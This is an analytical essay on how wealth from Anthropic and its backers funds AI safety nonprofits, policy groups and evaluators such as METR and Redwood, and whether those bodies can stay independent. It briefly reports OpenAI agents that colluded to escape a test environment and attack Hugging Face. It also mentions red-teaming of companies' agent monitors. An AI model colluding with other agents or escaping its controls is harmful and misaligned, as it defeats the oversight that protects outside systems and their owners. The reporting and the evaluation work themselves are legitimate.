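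The latest Good Ventures return that Protos found reports $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of listed shares, but it groups private equity and venture capital under general headings and does not mention Anthropic. The Anthropic shares could be under one of those headings, or the return could describe the foundation's assets before the transfer, as it would if it covered 2024.

Anthropic's prospectus was the next chance to learn more. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026 and released the public version on 26 October. The SEC allows confidential drafts if the company publishes them and the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* by AllMind, which sells software built partly on Anthropic's models.

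A prospectus must name the directors, the top executives, anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares and, in general, anyone selling in the offering. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amazon and Google would each hold more than 5 percent. The shareholder table also covers the seven founders, and Financial Express' *How much will Anthropic's 7 co-founders each pocket if the IPO hits* notes that it includes shares they hold through trusts. Anthropic therefore had no duty to name a nonprofit with 0.8 percent unless the nonprofit was selling. At the offer price, an investor with no role at the company could have owned roughly $50 billion in shares without having to appear in the table.

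For now, the public record ends with the transfer in early 2025. It may extend further now that Anthropic is a listed company, because Good Ventures names its listed shares individually. If Good Ventures owned the shares directly at the end of 2026, its return for that year should name them. That return may not appear until November 2027. If Anthropic is missing from it, the shares were probably sold or are held elsewhere.

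The missing name would matter more if the couple could still keep the gains. They have said they can't, and nothing in the public record contradicts them. But outsiders can't yet confirm this, or see who decides when the nonprofit sells or what it does with the money.

### Policy groups in Washington

The couple's money became a political issue in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI one of the main subjects in Congress and new policy groups were opening in Washington. Matsakis looked at who paid for several of these groups and found sources ranging from a publicly recorded grant to donors whom nobody would name.

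The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studied the risks of the most advanced models, got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so a careful reader could trace the money from Moskovitz and Tuna through Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities to the institute, but a congressional aide reading one of the institute's papers was unlikely to do so.

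Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur, told Matsakis that he was the sole funder of another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a claim outsiders could not verify.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute disclosed the least. Its founder, Daniel Colson, said its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Within about two months of its launch, the institute had met two dozen lawmakers, and Axios and Vox had covered its research and polling. People who saw the polls could not tell whether the donors owned shares in an AI company, or in a competitor that stood to gain from stricter rules. Colson was asking lawmakers to act on a contested question, so his donors' interests were relevant to how much weight lawmakers should give his polls, even if the donors had a harmless reason for staying anonymous, such as avoiding other fundraisers.

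Colson had once helped run a project to found effective altruism groups at universities, but by 2023 he was keeping his distance from the movement. Matsakis saw Colson's institute as part of the same intellectual tradition, which is a fair description of its ideas but doesn't show that its anonymous donors were the movement's large donors.

Politico was following the same groups' influence in the United States and Britain that autumn. It covered the Horizon fellowships, which Open Philanthropy helped fund and which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy also funded work at RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to both in its public database, but lawmakers do not normally see a grant record attached to a memo from their own staff.

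Scientific societies have paid for fellowships like these since the 1970s, placing scientists in Congress because its offices have small budgets and few technical specialists. In AI policy, however, one couple supplied much of the outside money. When a dozen societies with different interests each pay for a fellow, their biases may partly cancel out, but fellows funded by the same grantmaker are more likely to share its assumptions, even if it never contacts them.

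### Political money for and against regulation

By 2026, AI companies and their employees were also paying for political groups. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* examined Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards on AI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes it, so Transformer was criticising people on its own donors' side of the debate.

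Public First Action has disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs: Public First, the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values. Because Anthropic's money could not be used for this, Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million came from other donors, whose names the public could not learn.

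Six people had given to the super PACs directly, and their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit seemed "pretty standard". Public First Action said its policy was not to comment on donors.

Two groups with other aims use the same legal form, the advocacy nonprofit, and keep their donors private. Build American AI promotes the lighter federal rules that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z prefer, and Innovation Council Action supports the Trump administration's approach. When Transformer compared them with Public First Action, only Public First Action was sending money to super PACs, so on that point the group that campaigned for openness was using the less open method. The comparison does not show which side spent more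 secret money overall, since all three could withhold their donors' names.

### The allegations of autumn 2026

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of scaring the public to win regulations that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, found the charge convenient for Anthropic's opponents and thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. A year later, several writers extended the charge to a whole network of donors and nonprofits.

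Kevin Bass published a long Substack post in mid-September 2026 that drew nearly five million views. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for the nonprofits that evaluate Anthropic's models and for journalism that spreads fear of AI, which in turn raised the value of the shares. Protos summarised his argument and said it had not checked whether it was true. Crozier (2026) made a related claim three days later in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet.

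Some of the funding links are real. Coefficient Giving's database records two grants to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its money as of 2025. Wilcox (2026) writes in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column in the right-wing outlet Blaze Media, that Tarbell places journalists in newsrooms, including the Guardian's. But calling these donors "Anthropic allies" is a stretch, because an early investor in a company may share its opinions, oppose them or take no interest in its lobbying.

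The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, made the strongest accusation, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown in AI development. Its argument follows a chain of events from July to September 2026, starting when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

The Review writes that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape their test environment and gain unauthorised access to outside systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The error doesn't affect the argument about funding, but it suggests that readers should check the other details.

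Two days after the date the Review gives for the attack's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills in Congress. The Review points out that Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. US law bars companies from giving their own money to federal candidates, so such rankings count gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. The attack explains the timing of the bills, and Lieu's press release cited it, though the gifts could have helped the company get the lawmakers' attention.

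On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The Review set out to link both to effective altruism, with mixed results:

- Page Hedley of Guidelight had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which the Review says received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. He worked there from 2024 to 2025, at least a year after the Future Fund had closed.
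- Steven Adler of Guidelight had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, the Review calls an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress, and he has written about how his views differ from those of effective altruists. Adler had also worked on safety at OpenAI, which is at least as likely to have shaped his opinions.
- Adler gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose money the Review traces mostly to Public First and from there to Anthropic. The condition on Anthropic's $20 million breaks that link, at least for the payments that Transformer examined.
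- Encode took money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Review writes that Tallinn founded and leads both. He is the fund's main donor and one of several people who founded the institute.

The Review's links are stronger for the report that METR and Redwood Research published on the attack in August. Redwood had received most of its early money from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, had worked at Open Philanthropy and is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR grew out of. A reader may reasonably want to know this before relying on the report. The Review also lists old forum accounts, student clubs and a former romance, which show only that people in a small field know each other.

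The best evidence of planning concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was among the first to repost the announcement, though the Journal's article had given anyone who followed the subject 18 minutes' notice. Wilcox adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. Someone clearly prepared the announcement, but people who want attention for a resignation often arrange an interview in advance. Coxon or an advocacy group could have paid the firm, and a link to the large donors would require evidence of who did.

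Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came last, on 12 September. According to the Review, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours. If they were part of a plan by effective altruists, the plan would have had to include Anthropic's main competitors, one of them run by Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI years before. A simpler explanation is that the attack had frightened people in all these companies, and none of them wanted to slow down alone.

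### Shared funding and coordination

The Review relies heavily on the groups having donors in common, which proves little in a field with so few large donors. Suppose 90 percent of AI safety groups have taken money from at least one of Coefficient Giving, the SFF and the Future of Life Institute. Then there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that five groups picked at random have all done so, even if they have never spoken to each other.

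If groups in a coordinated campaign were certain to share these donors, the links would be only 1.7 times as likely with a campaign as without one. A reader who initially thought coordination 20 percent likely should therefore raise that to only about 30 percent after learning of the links, since the odds rise from 1:4 to about 1.7:4. If only half of all groups had such donors, the same discovery would raise the probability to almost 90 percent. Concentrated funding therefore makes it easy to suspect coordination because groups share donors, but hard to test that suspicion.

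Coordination would not be improper in itself. Guidelight and Encode openly supported the letter, and groups on every side of American politics plan campaigns together. The serious charge is that donors secretly directed people who claimed to be independent, or did so to enrich Anthropic. The claim about enriching Anthropic fits badly with how some of these people behaved. Coxon attacked Anthropic by name. Calvin published a list of complaints about the company, including a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law, and Amodei answered him at length, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes. A donor who wanted to raise Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to have chosen these messages, though people who share donors can quarrel in public and still cooperate on other matters.

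The Stanford Review printed no reply from the groups it named. Elsewhere, Tarbell has maintained that donors do not control its reporting, and METR says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Moskovitz answered that he no longer gains personally from the shares. None of these replies addresses whether the groups planned the summer's events together, and tax returns could not show that either, because they don't record conversations. Bass asked for a congressional investigation. A committee that can demand documents could obtain the communications firm's contract, the groups' messages before the letter and before Coxon's resignation, and any conditions attached to their grants.

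## Wealth from AI companies and the independence of outside evaluators

A simpler version of Bass's allegation requires no secret plan. When an AI company's shares rise, its founders, employees and early investors get richer. Some of them give money away, and because many of them worry about AI, part of it goes to safety nonprofits. A few of those nonprofits test the company's models or review its safety practices. Their staff can work out for themselves that a report that hurts the company may leave their donors with less to give, or less willing to give it.

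The sums grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. At the offer price in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to an AP article carried by WFTV.

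Most of this money will probably go to other causes. Poverty and animal welfare charities were already preparing for it, and the first post-listing gift that AP mentions is one founder's planned donation to a savings programme for American children. But even a small share would be a large sum for AI safety. If the founders gave away $112 billion over 20 years and 2 percent of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $112 million a year, nearly as much as McAleese's four funds granted in 2022.

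### Which promises bind

The founders' pledge is voluntary, and they can withdraw it, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS notes in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. A founder who loses interest in philanthropy or decides the money would do more good inside Anthropic can keep the shares.

Anthropic itself has pledged 5 percent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund could get a further 2 percent each time the company's valuation rises by half above set levels, if the board agrees. The fund may not pay for lobbying or political contributions. The plan still needed stockholder approval when Anthropic announced it in October. Because Anthropic owns the fund outright, it would keep control of the shares, which it would give up by donating them to an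 independent foundation.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme that matches their pledges of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic matches their gifts with Class N shares, which carry no general votes. Under Anthropic's prospectus, these usually become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so a charity that receives them can raise cash but gains almost no say in the company. Employees cannot take back shares they have already transferred to a charity or a donor-advised fund, but a promise to transfer shares later is binding only if its terms are enforceable.

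Estimates of the total vary widely. Anthropic said that the fund and its other schemes would devote roughly 20 percent of its shares to the "public good", which would be $300 billion at the IPO valuation. Dagens PS reports that TechCrunch put the commitments of the company and its staff at about $156 billion. The two figures evidently cover different promises or are based on different share prices, and both are estimates of what people might eventually give.

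Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price had already fallen below the $83 offer price by the Tuesday after the listing. A nonprofit that hired staff in November because it expected gifts in the spring would risk a further fall in the price. The Future Fund's grantees took a similar risk when they left jobs for money that had not arrived.

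### What differs from FTX

FTX's gifts came from a business that was misusing its customers' deposits, whereas Anthropic sells a product that many companies pay for. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Before the IPO, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

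Shareholders were still paying mostly for expected growth. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion a year, so its $1.1 trillion valuation was roughly 16 times its annual revenue. Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If customers' spending grew more slowly than Anthropic had planned for, the shares could lose half their value even if everyone had acted honestly.

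Such a fall would shrink future gifts but would not oblige charities to repay old ones. Jeff Kaufman, who heads SecureBio Detection, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. His employer, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviews Anthropic's models. But the law mostly supports him. A founder's shares belong to the founder, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, its estate would have no claim to what the founder had given away.

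Cash gifts from the Public Benefit Fund could be an exception. The fund belongs to Anthropic, and a bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts made by an insolvent company or its subsidiary. The risk is remote while Anthropic has so much cash, but a cautious recipient would treat $1 million from the fund differently from $1 million from a founder.

### A nonprofit when the shares halve

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million. People whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares supply $6 million, Good Ventures supplies $2 million, and donors with no link to AI supply the remaining $2 million. Now suppose the shares lose half their value.

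| What the donors do | Anthropic donors | Good Ventures | Others | Budget | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their gifts the same in dollars | $6.0M | $2.0M | $2.0M | $10.0M | 0% |
| Anthropic donors give the same number of shares | $3.0M | $2.0M | $2.0M | $7.0M | 30% |
| The same, and Good Ventures cuts its grants in line with its assets | $3.0M | $1.5M | $2.0M | $6.5M | 35% |
| Anthropic donors wait for the price to recover | $0 | $2.0M | $2.0M | $4.0M | 60% |

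The third row assumes that Good Ventures holds $12 billion in Anthropic shares, the upper estimate for Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at the IPO valuation, in addition to the $10.1 billion in assets on its tax return. If the shares lost half their value, Good Ventures' wealth would fall by 27 percent. Two donors who look independent on a list of funders can therefore lose money at the same time.

The evaluator could prepare by selling donated shares immediately and asking for multi-year commitments in dollars. A $5 million reserve could cover the 30 percent cut for 20 months.

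The same numbers give a rough idea of which pressure matters more. Suppose the evaluator publishes a damaging report and the shares fall by 5 percent, though few reports would move the price of a trillion-dollar company nearly that much. If the donors keep giving the same number of shares, the evaluator loses $300,000, or 3 percent of its budget. If the donors are offended and leave, it loses $6 million, which is 20 times as much. In this example the evaluator has far more to lose from offending its donors than from a lower share price, although critics usually stress its interest in the share price.

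### METR's donors and its rules

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It measures what AI systems can do without human help and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe.

METR's published list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview and the German charity Effektiv Spenden, and several rich individuals. METR also earns a small income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. The list doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it is incomplete and gives no amounts, so readers can't tell which donors METR would struggle to replace.

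Some of METR's money comes from people with links to Anthropic's shares. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round. Individuals from Jane Street, which bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's estate sold, also support METR. Tallinn's link is stronger because he decides where his money goes, while the Jane Street link is weak because an employee's gift may have nothing to do with the firm's investments.

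METR does not accept funding from AI companies, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", a condition that also appears in METR's *Why donate?*. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold her shares in that company to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest.

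The current rule stops Anthropic's staff from giving directly to METR, but it seems that Anthropic wealth could still reach METR in two other ways. As worded, the rule does not cover shareholders who work elsewhere, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, and it might not cover indirect gifts. If an Anthropic employee gave $1 million to a pooled fund and the fund's manager then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. METR could close this gap by asking each fund how much of its money comes from AI companies' staff.

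METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, for general research as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed this among the incentives that might conflict with METR's independence. An evaluator needs access to the model it is testing, so finding better donors wouldn't remove this dependence. But it could pay the ordinary price for the models it uses in other research, or publish what the free use would have cost.

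In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubled this to get a yearly rate of $142 million, which is misleading because some donors may have committed money for several years and METR may not have another six months like those. The $71 million is still a large change from 2024, when the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at roughly $17 million.

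METR needs so much money partly because, as Barnes explained, it has to hire people who could otherwise work for AI companies, which pay very well. When those companies' shares rise, their employees have more to give away, but an evaluator also has to pay more to keep its own staff from leaving for those companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR as one group that could do the work. Anthropic first announced an eight-week agreement with METR. By October six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and use of internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

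Anthropic gave up the right to block what the six researchers publish. It can ask METR to remove only customers' data, material protected by legal privilege and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

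Before these terms appeared, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

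The publication terms partly address this concern because they prevent Anthropic from quietly burying a bad report, but they don't give METR authority over the company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank can't send its supervisor away, and the supervisor can order it to correct serious problems. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic decides whether to renew its access. An evaluator would face these limits even if its donors were fully independent.

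### Redwood Research

Redwood Research depends much more visibly on Moskovitz and Tuna's money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate.

In that case the financial interest favored a harsh report, because Redwood was investigating Anthropic's main competitor and bad findings could in theory have raised the value of the couple's Anthropic shares. OpenAI chose Redwood anyway and presumably knew who funded it. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, again with OpenAI's cooperation, and found several new weaknesses.

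Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan's argument fits Redwood better than METR, which also gets money from governments and foundations whose wealth is unrelated to AI.

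### Bass's allegation, link by link

Most of Bass's (2026) post concerns the finances of donors and nonprofits, though he called it "an audit of Anthropic's finances". He described a loop in which Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund METR and alarming journalism, which then raise the shares' value.

Bass wrote that Good Ventures held Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion and that this was most of its portfolio. The couple have not named the nonprofit that holds the shares, and the sum matches Forbes's upper estimate of their stake at the May 2026 valuation. Added to the $10.1 billion on Good Ventures' tax return, the shares would make up 43 percent of the total, which is less than most of it. At the IPO valuation they would make up 54 percent, so Bass's claim may have become true two months after it was made.

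Bass called Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network that includes METR. The records show large grants from Coefficient Giving to Redwood and Tarbell, but the evidence for METR is thinner and does not support the word "overwhelming". Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still part of it, and some of the couple's money may since have reached METR through other funds. Bass also said METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is false if he meant it literally, since METR takes no money from AI companies.

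Bass inferred that METR needed Anthropic not to fail, and that nobody should therefore trust METR's reviews. Such an incentive is a good reason to check the reviews, but METR doesn't seem to have been afraid to criticise in them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on how they differed. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, much the same result as at OpenAI in October.

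A biased evaluator could still criticize some of a company's arguments while avoiding a finding that would seriously hurt it. A better test for bias would be to give the same evidence to a second team with no money from AI companies and compare the conclusions. Only Anthropic or a government could arrange that, because Anthropic controls the evidence.

Bass inferred that articles by the journalists whom Tarbell supports raise the value of Anthropic. The incentive he describes exists in theory. If Tarbell's $3.7 million in grants raised the value of a $7.7 billion stake by even 0.05 percent, the stake would gain more than the grants had cost. But an article on the dangers of AI could raise the price by impressing readers with the product's power, or lower it by leading lawmakers to restrict the product, and no investor can tell in advance which will happen. Bass did not provide measurements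 of either effect.

Finally, Bass claimed that none of the parties could leave the loop, because the nonprofits need the money and Anthropic needs the publicity. These organisations do draw on the same small community. But Coefficient Giving funded AI safety for years before Anthropic existed, with money Moskovitz made at Facebook. If Anthropic failed, the nonprofits would have to make cuts, but most could survive.

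The replies to Bass were narrower than his accusation. Moskovitz denied any personal benefit, and Berger denied that the shares went to Coefficient Giving. Both denials can be true even if a nonprofit's next grant depends partly on Anthropic's share price. METR addresses this concern more directly in its conflict-of-interest policy, where, as Protos quotes it, METR promises to seek "broad and independent funders". If METR's list of supporters included the amounts they gave, readers could check how far it has kept that promise.

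### Employees as donors

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for independent bodies to review the company's safety claims and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, soon raised the difficulty that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best able to do such reviews.

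How much the rule excludes depends on what counts as a financial interest. An evaluator that keeps donated Anthropic shares has one by any definition. An evaluator that receives cash from an Anthropic employee who has just sold shares owns no stake in the company, but it may want the same employee to give again next year. A narrow definition would allow the cash donation, even though the evaluator that receives it may be under more pressure than the one that keeps shares.

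Donors can also affect scrutiny by deciding which groups get enough money to exist. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, wrote that PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the new Anthropic money. It quoted a forum user who expected donors from the industry to be reluctant "to bite the hand that feeds them".

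Elmore's explanation is possible, but a refusal is poor evidence of a motive. Coefficient Giving might have sent the same letter because it thought that street protests don't work, or that Moskovitz would dislike being associated with them. Tallinn is a partial counterexample. He was an early Anthropic investor, yet his fund's recommenders supported MIRI in 2024, although MIRI wants to stop the work that Anthropic does. The evidence for Elmore's explanation would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had funded protests against OpenAI and refused similar ones against Anthropic.

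Karnofsky has also argued for measures that let companies reduce risks without slowing down. A donor who shares this view would fund better testing rather than a campaign to stop training. Even if such donors are sincere, their choices would leave Anthropic with many constructive critics and few hostile ones.

### Ways to make evaluators less dependent

In a pooled fund, a manager chooses who receives the donors' money, so an annoyed donor can't easily punish one evaluator. This works only if donors have no say over individual grants and can't withdraw their money at short notice. Pooling gives little protection against a fall in share prices. If 60 percent of the pool comes from Anthropic's staff, a fall in the company's share price could reduce funding for every recipient, including those that never dealt with a donor from the company.

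Governments can fund evaluators without considering Anthropic's share price. The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office already support METR. But a government that wants its AI industry to beat a foreign competitor may not welcome a damaging report, and a new administration can end a contract within months. Public funding is therefore safest for an evaluator when it comes from more than one government.

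A levy would make the companies pay without letting them choose whom they paid. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, is a precedent, because it is funded mainly by fees it charges those banks. If Anthropic paid 0.1% of its revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, it would contribute about $67 million a year, close to what METR raised in its best six months. A public body would set the fee and assign evaluators to companies, so a company could not reward a lenient evaluator. A levy would require a law, and those seeking influence would turn to the appointment of the people who run the body.

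Some evaluators would rather have the companies pay them directly. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation for their work, as in larger and older industries. Payment would reduce their need for donors and clarify each side's obligations. But a company that picks and pays its own evaluator can hire a different one after a bad report. Financial auditors have the same problem, but the law regulates them closely and penalizes them for approving false accounts, while no comparable law covers AI evaluators.

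An evaluator could decide on its own to limit how much of its budget comes from any donor. If the limit is 15 percent for each donor, five Anthropic employees could each give 12 percent and together supply 60 percent, so the limit has to apply jointly to everyone whose wealth depends on the same company. Under a joint cap of 25 percent, the evaluator in the earlier example, with $4 million from other sources, could accept at most $1.33 million from these donors. If the shares lost half their value and the donors gave the same number of them, its budget would fall by 12.5 percent instead of 30. But that budget would start at $5.33 million, a little over half of what it could have had, and a small evaluator may miss dangers that a larger one would find.

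Full disclosure is the easiest remedy. The research group Epoch AI, which runs widely used tests of AI models, lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its amount and date. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. The list lets readers judge Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving without relying on a viral post, though it doesn't reduce that dependence. An evaluator could also disclose the value of any free model access it receives and ask large donors whether they own shares in any company it reviews.

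METR could publish such a list and adopt a joint cap within weeks, while a levy might take years. Even with both the list and the cap, a company could still withdraw an evaluator's access after a bad report unless a law, or a contract the company could not end early, prevented it.
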